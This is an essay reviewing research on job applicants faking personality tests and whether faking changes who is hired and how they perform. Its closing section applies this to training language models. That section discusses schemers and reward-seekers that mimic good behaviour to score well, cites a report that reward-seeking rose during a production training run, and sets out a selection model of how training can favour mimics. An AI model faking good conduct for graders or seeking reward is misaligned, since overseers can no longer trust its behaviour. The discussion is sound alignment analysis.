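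Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, contacted people who had taken a test when applying for a job and asked them to take it again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a margin the researchers allowed for chance. Some test developers have doubted that faking is common, and a 1986 test manual called it "virtually non-existent" among job applicants. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) point out in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* that this view relied on studies of students, for whom the scores hardly mattered, and of military personnel who took the test after being sworn in.

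### Applicants at a ski resort

Rosse and colleagues tested 197 applicants and 73 current employees of a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. Most of the applicants wanted seasonal work as housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers or desk clerks. The test included a distortion scale, meant to identify people who deliberately make themselves look good. Items on these scales typically describe small virtues that hardly anyone has, such as never being late. The researchers assured the employees that management wouldn't see their individual answers.

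On average, applicants scored 1.1 standard deviations higher than employees on the distortion scale. The researchers classed applicants as extreme distorters if they scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average. They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, the trait that most consistently predicts job performance.

| Applicants accepted | Number accepted | Extreme distorters | Share |
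|---|---|---|---|
| All | 162 | 21 | 13% |
| Top 50% | 81 | 19 | 23% |
| Top 30% | 49 | 16 | 33% |
| Top 20% | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Top 10% | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Top 5% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The ranking was hypothetical, since the firm also used an ability test and an interview.

The 88% figure comes from only eight people. If we treat them as a random sample of similar high scorers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to almost 100%. The rows also overlap, so the same seven people raise the share in every row. Only two of the next eight applicants in the ranking were extreme distorters.

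Extreme distorters were also concentrated near the top of the ranking below the first eight applicants, though less strongly. They made up seven of the next 24 applicants (29%), compared with seven of the remaining 130 (5%).

### What a distortion scale measures

A high score on a distortion scale could come from faking or from real virtue. Someone who truthfully claims never to be late is presumably conscientious, so honest answers alone could produce some correlation between distortion and conscientiousness scores. Among the employees, who had nothing to gain, the distortion scale correlated at 0.23 on average with the six components of conscientiousness, and at 0.41 with dutifulness. Among applicants, the average correlation was 0.43.

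This overlap probably explains only part of the rise. Suppose that if nobody faked, the distortion scale would correlate at 0.3 with overall conscientiousness, a little above its average correlation with the components of that trait, and that both scores are normally distributed. If 13% of applicants count as extreme distorters, they would make up about 23% of the top fifth and 26% of the top tenth. The actual figures were 44% and 56%. But the estimate of the correlation is rough because it comes from only 73 employees. A correlation of 0.55 would give 33% and 42%, and samples of 32 and 16 people are too small to rule those figures out.

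There is better evidence that most of the extreme distorters were distorting. Eighteen percent of applicants scored higher on the distortion scale than any employee did, and the extreme distorters were the top 13%, so no employee scored as high as they did. If their scores reflected real virtue, the applicants would have included many exceptionally virtuous people and the staff none. That is unlikely, because the firm had been hiring similar people from the same labor market for years. But some of the extreme distorters may have been nearly as conscientious as they claimed, and they would have ranked high even if they had answered honestly.

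A less extreme threshold would have led to more mistakes. *Examining the Effectiveness of the Identify and Removal Faking Correction Strategy* (Nie, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which people told to fake scored only about one standard deviation higher on such scales than people told to be honest. If the two groups' scores form bell curves that far apart, a threshold halfway between them would mean wrongly clearing 31% of the fakers and wrongly accusing 31% of the honest people. Rosse and colleagues set their threshold high enough to avoid most false accusations, but they probably missed many people who faked moderately.

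Subtracting each applicant's distortion score from her conscientiousness score reduced the number of extreme distorters from seven to four in the top eight and from 14 to eight in the top 32, but only from nine to eight in the top 16. Some reduction was inevitable, because the subtraction moves people with high distortion scores down the ranking whether or not they faked. The reduction therefore doesn't confirm that the scale identifies fakers.

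Newer methods look for signs of faking in the pattern of a person's answers. Nie simulated hiring with two of these methods, one based on machine learning, and removed the applicants they flagged. This lowered the share of fakers among those selected at every selection ratio, though it didn't make the selected group better on average. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, also use response times. Most earlier models assume that a person's traits and faking jointly influence every answer, while theirs allows the person to change strategy during the test.

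### Students who thought they were applying for a job

*Examining the Role of Applicant Faking in Hiring Decisions* (Peterson, Griffith and Converse, 2009) compared each person's answers as an applicant with their honest answers, instead of using distortion scales. The researchers told 370 psychology students that a university consulting firm was hiring customer service representatives. The students filled in an application form, a 12-item conscientiousness scale and an ability test. The researchers then revealed that there was no job and asked the students to answer the conscientiousness items again as honestly as possible.

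Scores could range from 12 to 60. The average was 46.5 when the students thought they were applying and 43.4 when they answered honestly. The researchers called a student a faker if the applicant score was more than 8.23 points above the honest one, a margin that allows for chance variation in both scores. By this definition, 19.5% of the students were fakers. They made up 29.7% of the top 30% by applicant score, 28.4% of the top 20% and 40.5% of the top 10%.

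The share of fakers rises less steadily than the last figure suggests. Fifteen of the top 37 students, the top tenth, were fakers, but only six of the next 37 were, which is below the rate in the whole sample. The share then rose again, to 12 of the next 37. The estimate for the top tenth is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%.

### How a difference score can create fakers

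A more serious problem is that the study defines faking as the applicant score minus the honest score, so anything that raises the applicant score also raises measured faking. The students with the highest applicant scores will include many who happened to score unusually high that time. Their honest scores will tend to be lower even if they didn't fake, because of regression to the mean.

If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and correlate at r, then

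correlation between score change and applicant score = √[(1 − r)/2]

In this study r was 0.42, which gives a correlation of 0.54. Peterson and colleagues report 0.56, which is higher because the applicant scores were slightly more spread out. The formula gives the same result whether students' scores changed because of faking, a different mood or careless answers. For the same reason, score change is negatively correlated with the honest score, at −0.52 in this study.

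Chance alone can therefore make fakers seem more common near the top. If nobody faked and scores varied only by the amount used to set the 8.23-point margin, about 2.5% of all students would still be counted as fakers, and about 6% of those in the top tenth by applicant score. So the doubling in the share of fakers that the study found between the whole sample and the top tenth is not by itself evidence that deliberate fakers rise to the top.

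Chance of this kind can't explain why 19.5% of students counted as fakers, since it would produce only 2.5%. But the answers may have been more erratic than the margin assumes. One student's score rose by 46 points, out of a possible 48, and another's fell by 38. Neither looks like an applicant polishing an honest answer. And if students changed their answers mainly to get the job, those who wanted it more should have raised their scores more, but interest in the job correlated at only 0.09 with the size of the change.

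Nobody fakes a lower conscientiousness score to get a job that calls for organization, so the number of large falls can be used to estimate how many of the large rises were noise. If the changes in score were normally distributed with the reported average and standard deviation, about 10% of scores would have fallen by more than 8.23 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the same calculation gives 29% for rises of that size, and only 19.5% of scores rose that much.

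The 3.2-point increase in the average score is more convincing evidence of faking, since random errors would cancel out. The order of the two tests doesn't seem to explain the increase either. A subgroup of 132 students had answered the conscientiousness items honestly a month before the supposed application, and 17.3% of them counted as fakers, compared with 20.6% of the others.

Peterson and colleagues also report that none of the fakers in the top 10% or top 20% would have been selected on their honest scores. At the 10% cut-off, this follows almost automatically from the definition of a faker. Nobody can score above 60, so a student whose honest score was 52 or more couldn't rise by the 8.23 points needed to count as one. If the honest scores were roughly normally distributed, it took about 54 to be in the top tenth, so highly conscientious students who exaggerated slightly couldn't be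 counted as fakers.

The definition also helps explain the wide range that Griffith and colleagues found. According to Peterson and colleagues, Griffith's team used two margins, one that allows for chance in a single score and a larger one that allows for chance in both scores. A smaller margin catches more real fakers but also mislabels more honest people as fakers.

Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014), in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures, Hiring Decisions*, made the same kind of comparison for 162 people who had applied for pharmaceutical sales jobs and been hired. About half counted as fakers on at least one scale. This figure should be higher than one for a single scale, because each extra scale gives a person another chance to exceed the margin by accident. The sample included no rejected applicants, so the study can't show whether fakers were more common among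 those hired than among those turned down.

### Adding an ability test

Few employers hire on personality scores alone. Peterson and colleagues used their students' ability scores to compare four other ways of choosing the same number of people.

| Method | Fakers in top 30% | Fakers in top 20% | Fakers in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness alone | 29.7% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| Ability and conscientiousness, equal weight | 26.1% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
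| Both, with more weight on ability | 20.7% | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| Drop those below average in conscientiousness, then rank by ability | 27.0% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| Drop those with low ability, then rank by conscientiousness | 27.0% | 28.8% | 29.7% |

At the strictest cut-off, every combination selected fewer fakers than conscientiousness alone. However, the only statistically significant reduction in the table is the fall from 29.7% to 20.7% in the top 30%.

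Peterson and colleagues stress that the share of fakers never dropped below 20.3%, but it could hardly have dropped further. Ability was almost unrelated to score change, with a correlation of 0.02, so a firm that hired on ability alone would still expect 19.5% of its hires to be fakers. An ability test helps only by reducing the weight given to scores that people can inflate, not by detecting faking.

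For the same reason, a stricter cut-off matters less when it applies mainly to ability. When the researchers dropped the half with lower conscientiousness scores and ranked the rest by ability, fakers made up 27% of both the top 30% and the top 10%. Whether more selective employers hire more fakers therefore depends on which test they make stricter.

The ability test had a clearer effect on how many of the selected fakers were chosen only because they faked. Under selection on conscientiousness alone, nearly all of them would have been rejected on their honest scores. With more weight on ability, that fell to 60% to 64%, because some fakers had enough ability to be chosen anyway.

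Komar, Brown and Robie (2008), in *Exploring the Impact of Faking on Multi-Stage Selection Systems*, were less optimistic. They simulated hiring in several stages and concluded that other measures would not offset the harm faking does. But they looked at performance rather than the number of fakers hired, and a combination of tests could reduce that number without removing the harm.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on labeling individuals

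In 2003, Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton avoided having to identify fakers by giving some people an incentive to fake, asking others to answer honestly, and ranking everyone together. According to Peterson and colleagues' summary, the people with the incentive were more likely to be selected, particularly when only a small share was chosen.

The researchers knew each person's group without looking at the test scores, so neither the overlap between scales nor a difference score could have created the pattern. But the experiment measures the effect of having an incentive to fake, and some people with that incentive will still answer honestly.

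Simulations avoid the problem in another way, because the researchers decide who fakes. Rosse and colleagues cite 1996 simulations by Zickar, Rosse and Levin, in which faking changed the order of applicants near the top of the ranking and affected hiring most when employers accepted a small share of applicants. In *Faking and the Validity of Conscientiousness* (2008), Komar, Brown and colleagues simulated 4,500 combinations of conditions, varying how many people faked, how much fakers added to their scores, how much this amount differed between people, how faking related to conscientiousness and to performance, and how many applicants the firm accepted. All six factors affected the test's validity.

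Simulations show what follows from such assumptions without testing whether they are true, but they are useful for judging how large an effect to look for. If 20% of applicants are fakers, faking adds half a standard deviation to their scores, and the two groups are otherwise alike, fakers will make up 30% of the top 30%, 32% of the top 20%, 36% of the top 10% and 48% of the top 1%.

The first three figures are close to those Peterson and colleagues found. But the predicted increase from the top 30% to the top 10% is only six percentage points, and a study of 370 people is far too small to detect that reliably. Their results therefore fit either a steady rise or no further rise once the firm accepts fewer than a third of applicants. If faking adds a full standard deviation, the share rises from 40% in the top 30% to 55% in the top 10%, which would be easier to detect.

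The evidence that fakers are over-represented among high scorers is fairly strong, at least when a firm ranks people on a test that is easy to fake. It comes from the experiment with incentives and the ski-resort ranking, where the pattern persists without the top eight people. The evidence that their share keeps rising as the cut-off gets stricter is weaker. The ski-resort data and the experiment both suggest that it does, but the student data are too irregular to add much. These samples can't show what happens when a firm accepts one applicant in a hundred, where the result depends on the tails of the two groups' scores.

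Faking seems to have little effect on who is hired when selection is mild. Rosse and colleagues mention a 1992 study by Becker and Colquitt in which an employer accepted half of its applicants. Faking on a questionnaire about the applicants' backgrounds had little effect on who was hired.

### When applicants know how strict the selection is

In all of these rankings, applicants answered before the researchers chose a cut-off. Applicants might also fake more when they know a real employer is highly selective, which would increase faking in the pool before the employer selects anyone.

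*Effects of Perceived Selection Ratio on personality test faking* reports an experiment on this with 150 students. Half took a personality test with obvious items and half took one with subtler items. The researchers offered money to imitate the attraction of a job, and led different groups to expect a low, moderate or high selection ratio (the share of applicants selected). Average scores didn't differ significantly between these groups on either test. But each test had only 25 students per group, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and a difference half that size would still matter to an employer.

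Warning applicants might reduce faking, but the few who still fake can be a problem when an employer is choosing one person from a short list. Fahey (2017), in *The Construct Validity of the NEO PI-R Personality Inventory*, studied candidates for middle and senior management posts who had been formally warned that the assessment included measures to detect faking. He concluded that the warning had minimized faking but not eliminated it. When he simulated short lists of these candidates, people who had faked despite the warning could still rank first.

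## Whether faking makes hiring decisions worse

A candidate who fakes her way to the top of a short list may still be the best person for the job. Whether hiring her was a mistake depends on what she does after she starts work. Psychologists usually judge this by supervisors' ratings. They have much less often studied what employees do when no supervisor is looking, though that behavior matters more to the argument about mimics.

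### The case for not worrying

In 1990, Hough and four colleagues compared people whose answers to a personality test seemed accurate with people whose answers looked too good to be true. If faking ruins a test, it should predict much less well for the second group. Fewer than a third of the comparisons showed a significant difference in validity, according to *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007), a discussion among five former journal editors. Campion had also reviewed the literature up to 2002 and counted 18 studies of whether faking affects validity. Eight found an effect and ten found none. A 1996 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss also concluded that faking did little damage.

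The psychologist Robert Hogan, whose company sells personality tests, goes further and denies that there is a true self for an honest answer to reveal. In his view, people manage their reputations all the time, and those who do it skillfully on a questionnaire will also do it skillfully at work. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, call this the "faking is good" position and collect several statements of it. One of the former editors, John Hollenbeck, asks how someone who can't fake a personality item could work at Disney and smile at children who stamp on her feet. Another, Kevin Murphy, worries more about applicants who know the expected answer but fail to give it.

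The main evidence in Hogan Assessments' *Can Job Applicants Fake Personality Tests?* comes from about 5,000 rejected applicants who took the same test again six months later. They had a reason to change their answers, since the first set hadn't got them the job. But only 5% had significantly different scores, and only about half of those had improved.

Chance alone would produce about this result, because at the usual threshold 5% of people who haven't changed still show a significant difference, and half of those differences are increases. The retest is therefore good evidence that the applicants answered much the same way both times. But they wanted a job both times, so those who had faked the first time could have faked again. Tett and Simonet add that two other research teams found sizable increases when applicants retook a test. Hogan's applicants may also have thought that the personality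 test mattered little and worked on improving their other scores instead.

### Why the older studies could miss a loss

Counting significant results is a poor way to look for a small effect. If faking lowers a test's validity from 0.20 to 0.14, a study needs about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Most studies of hiring are far smaller, so many would find no significant effect even if faking always lowered validity by this much.

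The older studies also tended to identify fakers by their scores on distortion scales, which partly measure real virtue. *An Investigation of Faking* (Boyce, 2005) describes a 2002 test in which Smith and Ellingson compared job applicants with students who answered anonymously. The scales reflected personality about equally in both groups. If they had mainly detected faking, they should have reflected personality less among the applicants, who had a reason to fake. A study that splits people by such a scale therefore counts many honest people as fakers, which makes the supposed fakers look more like everyone else.

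Validity can also stay nearly the same while the people at the top of the ranking change. In the earlier example, where 20% of applicants add one standard deviation to their conscientiousness scores, fakers make up 55% of the top tenth. But the test's validity falls by only 7%, for example from 0.20 to 0.186, because most applicants answer honestly. If the employer hires the top tenth, the average actual conscientiousness of the people hired falls from 1.75 standard deviations above the mean to 1.57.

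Some older findings fit this pattern. Morgeson and colleagues mention two studies, one of them the ski-resort study, in which faking changed who would be hired without changing validity. Boyce retested real applicants under confidential conditions after they had been hired. He found that faking could alter their rank order. The results also leaned toward faking reducing the test's validity, but he couldn't show that it did.

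### The 2025 meta-analyses

Two more recent meta-analyses have enough data to detect a moderate loss. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) compares 80 pairs of samples, in which one group answered honestly and the other had a motive to look good. Depending on the trait, validity in the motivated group was 64% to 72% of that in the honest group, an average drop of 0.05 to 0.08. These figures imply a validity of roughly 0.2 for honest answers and 0.14 for motivated ones. Conscientiousness and emotional stability lost the most.

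In 55 of the pairs, researchers had told the motivated group to fake. The other 25 used real applicants, and validity fell there too. Validity also fell when the outcome was managers' ratings of job performance, the case where Hogan's theory most clearly predicts no drop.

*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compared hiring with settings such as staff assessments, where little depends on the answers. In matched samples, validity was 0.27 when the stakes were low and 0.12 when they were high. In unmatched studies, it was 0.17 and 0.13, respectively.

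Suppose a firm hires the top tenth of applicants by test score, and performance rises in a straight line with the score. The top tenth score 1.75 standard deviations above the applicant average, on average, so the average new employee's performance, also measured in standard deviations above the applicant average, is 1.75 times the test's validity.

| | Validity, honest or low stakes | Validity, motivated or high stakes | Performance of hires, honest or low stakes | Performance of hires, motivated or high stakes |
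|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speer and colleagues | about 0.20 | about 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Loy and colleagues, matched | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Loy and colleagues, unmatched | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Performance is measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, so hiring at random would give zero. Faking lowers the performance of the people hired in all three comparisons, but the firm still does better with the test than without it.

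The three comparisons give similar validities, between 0.12 and 0.14, for tests taken by people with a reason to fake. Their estimates of validity if everyone were honest differ more, so the estimated loss of validity ranges from about a quarter to more than half. Matching should make the comparison fairer, because unmatched studies may use different tests for different jobs. But Speer and colleagues' 80 matched pairs show a smaller loss than Loy's matched samples, so the highest estimate of the loss may be too high.

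Faking may not account for the whole gap in validity between employees and applicants. Researchers usually test employees at about the time they collect performance ratings, but wait months or years to find out how applicants perform. People and jobs change in the meantime, which would lower validity even if nobody faked. The delay can't easily explain the loss of validity in the experiments, where the two groups differ mainly in their instructions.

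Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) review recent research in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* and also conclude that faking reduces validity but leaves useful prediction. They call for larger samples of real applicants and for studies that test the same people under both conditions. The average result doesn't support the stronger claim that faking makes no difference or even helps. But the former editors had a point when they argued that low validity was a bigger problem than faking. Even with honest answers, a test with a validity of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in performance.

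### People who read the evaluator well

One reason a test might still work when people fake is that faking well takes a skill that is also useful on the job. In *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011) call this skill the ability to identify criteria, and define it as correctly perceiving what an evaluator is assessing.

Researchers measure how well candidates can tell what is being assessed mainly in assessment centers, where assessors rate candidates during exercises such as group discussions. After each exercise, candidates write down what they think the assessors were rating, with examples of relevant behavior. Trained raters then compare these guesses with the real criteria and score them from 0 to 3. If an exercise is meant to measure assertiveness, a candidate who thinks it measures cooperation may give way to the others and get a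 low mark, even though she could have been assertive if she had known.

Candidates' ability to identify the criteria they were being judged on correlated with their results at between 0.23 and 0.49 across assessment centers, interviews and personality tests. In a 1993 study, Kleinmann also found that the same candidate got better marks on the criteria she had identified than on those she had missed. Differences in general talent can't explain that result, since each person is compared with herself.

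Kleinmann and colleagues argue that skill at identifying criteria should also help on the job, because bosses and customers often don't state their expectations. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?* with 97 people who did a mock interview to practice for future applications. A situational interview asks candidates what they would do in a described situation, so it helps to know what the interviewer hopes to hear. Tett and Simonet list this study among several in which people who were better at identifying criteria also performed better at work.

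A skill that raises both test scores and job ratings makes the test predictive, whether or not the test measures the trait it is named after. Suppose the ability to read an evaluator correlates at 0.4 with test scores and at 0.3 with later job ratings, and nothing else connects the scores to the ratings. The test's validity, meaning its correlation with the ratings, is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the same value Loy and colleagues found for matched high-stakes samples. Real tests probably measure some of the intended trait as well. But if a test still usefully predicts ratings when applicants fake, that doesn't show that the trait is the reason.

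A loyal employee who studies the boss in order to serve him better is also good at reading evaluators, so evidence that people with this skill do well at work doesn't show that mimics do.

### Intelligence and mistaken fakers

General intelligence might explain part of the same pattern, since it helps people work out what an employer wants and also helps them do most jobs. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 studies with 46,265 participants. Outside selection, conscientiousness scores had no correlation with cognitive ability. The correlation was 0.08 among real applicants and 0.25 in laboratory studies, where researchers asked people to fake or to imagine applying for a job. Correlations for the other four traits in the standard five-trait model of personality followed the same order.

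This suggests that a personality test becomes partly an intelligence test when people have a reason to fake. But in real hiring the effect on conscientiousness scores is tiny, since a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of their variation. An employer who also gives an intelligence test gains little from this effect, because she has already measured intelligence directly.

The effect may be larger in the laboratory because everyone there is told to look good, so differences in skill decide who succeeds. Real applicants can also decide not to fake. In *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2009) studied 17,368 candidates for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. Among 88 questions about the candidates' past experience, they hid three about things that don't exist, such as how often the candidate had used the "Wentzel Technique"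 to solve a budget problem. Although candidates had been warned that the employer might check their answers, 24% claimed some experience with at least one of the three.

More able candidates were less likely to make such claims. But ability was more strongly related to the final score among those who made them than among those who didn't. The researchers suggest that able people often expect to do well honestly and think the gain from faking isn't worth the risk. They may also reason that if faking looks so easy, the employer must have a way to detect it. A more able pool of applicants might therefore contain fewer fakers, but each would be harder to beat.

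Many applicants who want to fake don't know how. Some applicants interviewed for a 2012 study by König and two colleagues thought employers would prefer answers in the middle of the scale, because extreme answers might look obstinate. Others thought the test was checking their consistency, so an honest answer to one question could discourage them from faking the next. Tests are usually scored much more simply, with the highest marks for agreeing strongly with every favorable statement.

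König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, asked 187 Swiss management assistants to imagine applying for a job, and offered 50 francs to the best 5%. Half of them first read a short explanation that the test averages the answers for each trait. They faked more on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness than the other half, who had read about something else. The effect on conscientiousness was medium-sized, about as large as earlier researchers had achieved with training courses. Hardly anyone in either group faked to the maximum.

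Boyce found that applicants faked more if they thought faking was common. Since both this belief and knowledge of the scoring can spread, the losses in the 2025 meta-analyses may change. They reflect what applicants knew and were willing to do when the researchers collected the data.

### Ratings and conduct when nobody is watching

A supervisor's rating reflects how an employee behaves, or appears to behave, in front of someone who judges her. A sincere employee and a successful mimic can therefore both earn high ratings, just as both can interview well. They should differ in what they do when they expect no one to find out, such as whether they call in sick to play golf.

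Supervisors can also be wrong about work they do see. Tett and Simonet point out that an employee may earn a good rating by explaining away her failures, or by working hard only when the boss is looking. If the skill that raised her test score also raises her rating in these ways, test scores and ratings will correlate even though neither reflects good work.

An example with made-up numbers shows how far the two outcomes can diverge. Suppose conscientiousness and skill at reading evaluators are unrelated, and each correlates at 0.2 with supervisors' ratings. Conduct when nobody is watching correlates at 0.3 with conscientiousness but doesn't correlate with that skill. Honest test answers reflect only conscientiousness, while faked answers reflect both traits equally.

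| | Honest answers | Faked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with supervisors' ratings | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with unobserved conduct | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Faking would have made the test worse at finding people who behave well on their own, but a firm that checked the test only against ratings would conclude that faking had improved it.

Hogan's theory can't capture this difference, because it treats a test answer as valid if it matches the reputation a person later earns. By that standard, a mimic whom nobody catches has answered correctly. That may be good enough for a firm that needs someone to be pleasant all day to customers, who are always there to see it, but not for a firm choosing someone to look after its money.

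Some fakers stop pretending once they have the job. Tett and Simonet distinguish applicants who say whatever they think the employer wants, and may later stop, from applicants who keep projecting the same image at work. Supervisors have a chance to notice the first kind, but ratings are least informative about the second, which includes the more persistent mimics.

Ingold and others found that people who faked more on a personality test received higher ratings from their supervisors, and took this as a reason to worry less about faking. The result could mean that fakers work better or that they also impress their bosses. Outcomes that are harder to influence by charm would help to separate the two explanations. According to Tett and Simonet, a 1998 study found that fakers did better in sales, while a 2020 study found no relationship between impression management and retail sales. Donovan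 and his colleagues found that fakers among pharmaceutical sales staff performed worse than the others. Even a consistent advantage in sales wouldn't show that fakers do better in other jobs, because persuading strangers is part of a salesperson's work.

Tett and Simonet cite three studies, from 1999, 2005 and 2011, in which people who faked more also engaged in more counterproductive behavior at work, a category that includes theft, lateness and false sick leave. Tett and Simonet see faking itself as a form of deviance, so they expect someone willing to deceive an employer during hiring to be willing to do so later.

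The correlation could arise without any such general willingness to deceive. People with low conscientiousness have the most room to exaggerate it, and they also tend to behave worse. In the student data from the previous section, the change in score correlated at −0.52 with the honest score. If honest conscientiousness correlates at −0.3 with misconduct, faking will correlate with misconduct at about 0.16 even if it indicates nothing else about a person. A better test would compare fakers with non-fakers who have the same honest score. The distinction may not matter to an employer who has hired someone who behaves badly either way, but it affects how much she can learn from a candidate's faking if she already knows how conscientious he is.

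Interview studies offer some evidence that faking is linked to character. In one study in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, people who scored low on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and fairness, reported more faking. Low scores on this trait also predict other unethical behavior. In a separate field study, however, people who reported more faking were no more successful in their interviews. Dishonest people may therefore be more likely to fake but no more likely to be hired.

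The 2011 study relied on employees' own reports of their misconduct. Someone who lied to get a job may also lie about stealing from the employer, which would make the true relationship between faking and misconduct stronger than the reported one. Candor could cause the opposite error. An employee who trusts the researchers may be frank about both her conscientiousness and her misconduct. Her frankness about conscientiousness widens the gap from her score as an applicant and makes her look like a bigger faker, so faking and misconduct will appear to be related even if they aren't. An employer's disciplinary records don't depend on employees' candor, but they include only the employees who were caught.

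## Where training differs from hiring

The evidence from hiring applies to AI systems to the extent that training resembles hiring. A job applicant arrives with motives that took decades to form and a reason to want the job, and the employer chooses once. Training a language model differs on each point. Some of these differences support the claim that selecting harder on behavior produces more convincing mimics, and others weaken it.

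### Training can change motives

Rejecting applicants doesn't change anyone's motives. Training can turn a mimic into a sincere system or the reverse, so this difference cuts both ways.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a system that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The system counts how often its environment has rewarded each choice in each situation, and makes each choice in proportion to that count. If people supply the rewards, its choices come to match theirs. Later training that rewards only finished tasks makes its choices diverge from theirs again.

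In a simple version, people have rewarded the system 90 times for obeying a rule and 10 times for breaking it to finish a task, so it breaks the rule 10% of the time. It would take 80 task-only rewards for the system to break the rule as often as it obeys, or 800 if it had ten times as much earlier experience. But earlier experience gives only partial protection, since the first system already breaks the rule 20% of the time after 13 task-only rewards. A system that forgets old experience is even more vulnerable.

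Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks, which may not behave like language models. Their model also describes what a system does but not why it does it. Rewarding a system for obeying a rule could produce one that obeys only to get the rewards.

### A model need not want anything from training

Every applicant wants something from the employer, even if only the wage, and so has a possible reason to fake. A model that has just learned to predict text needn't be aiming for high scores. This difference favors sincere systems, at least at the start.

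Some researchers go further and argue that reward shapes habits without becoming a goal. Training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action. If the model was thinking about dirty floors when it earned reward for sweeping, training strengthens those thoughts. Selecting for reward also doesn't guarantee a system that wants reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced people who want food, friends and sex, and many of them use contraception.

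The objection is weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch. A language model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about them may already occur occasionally. If attempts containing such thoughts score well, training can strengthen them. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking tended to rise over a production training run, so a model can apparently acquire the applicant's motive during training.

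### One decision or many small updates

An applicant has to fool the employer only once, but graders score a model repeatedly, so a mimic loses reward each time it slips. Repeated scoring also averages out luck but leaves the errors that graders make consistently, as happened with the three interviewers who all liked flattery.

Repeated updates therefore favor whichever motive has a consistent advantage, even a small one. If each update multiplied the odds of one motive over another by 1.001, 10,000 updates would multiply them by about 22,000. That advantage could belong to a mimic that exploits a predictable error or to a sincere system that wastes no effort on pretending.

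Training changes a system in small steps, which may also make schemers harder to produce. Carlsmith questions whether every step from another kind of system to a schemer would raise reward. A system that had acquired a long-term goal, but hadn't yet worked out that high scores would serve that goal, might score lower than before.

Training may change a schemer's goal, a risk that an applicant faking her way through an interview doesn't face. Once a schemer is faking good behavior, it behaves the same whether it wants paperclips or staples, so the reward no longer keeps its goal fixed and further updates might shift it. If a system expects its goal to drift anyway, it has less reason to scheme to protect that goal.

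### A wide search from one starting point

An employer who accepts one applicant in 20 can raise the share of any type by a factor of 20 at most. If one applicant in a million were a perfect mimic, at most one in 50,000 people hired would be one. Training has no such limit. A pattern of thought that appears in one attempt in a million can become the usual one if it happens to occur during training and training keeps strengthening it.

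But training starts from a particular model and mostly strengthens things the model already does sometimes. Whether this favors sincere systems or mimics depends on which behaviors are close to what the model already does. Carlsmith expects early training to point a model roughly toward the intended goal, because at that stage it must score well without understanding how its training works. That helps sincere systems and systems with useful habits. But the text from which models first learn may help mimics because, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues note, it is full of descriptions of evaluation and monitoring.

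### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model, which predicts a system's motives from how its developers select it. They start with a cognitive pattern, meaning any pattern of thought that influences what the system does, such as a wish to please users or a rule of thumb for fixing code.

A pattern's actions in training affect how much influence it will have in the released system. For example, when those actions produce a program that passes its tests, the grader scores the program, the algorithm strengthens the pattern, and the developers release the system. The more a pattern's actions in training add to that influence, the fitter the pattern is.

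Several motives can be maximally fit. Reward-seekers aim at the score itself, schemers aim at something that comes after release, and a suitable patchwork of motives aims at things that come before the score, such as passing tests. If only one way of behaving in training is fittest, all three will behave that way.

More pressure removes the patterns that are less fit, but it can't separate those that are equally fit. Suppose that before any selection a developer thinks there is a 0.1% chance of a schemer, a 0.4% chance of a reward-seeker and a 1.5% chance of a suitable patchwork. The other 98% is for systems that would score worse. If selection removes all of those, the chances rise to 5%, 20% and 75%. The chance of a mimic, meaning a schemer or a reward-seeker, has then risen from 0.5% to 25%, and more pressure wouldn't change that.

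After that, the ranking depends on priors, meaning here everything other than fitness that makes one motive more likely than another. These include how simple the motive is, how easily training can reach it, and how often the model already acts on it.

### How a head start can decide between equal motives

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows how the last of these could work. In this model, each update strengthens pattern i in proportion to

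pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is how often the pattern produces the model's attempts, rᵢ is its average score, and r̄ is the average score of all attempts. Two motives that score equally well have the same second factor, but the more common one has a larger first factor, so it pulls further ahead.

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Of these successes, 60% come from one motive and 40% from another. Successes score 1 and failures score 0.

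| Attempts that succeed | Successes that come from the motive that started ahead |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |

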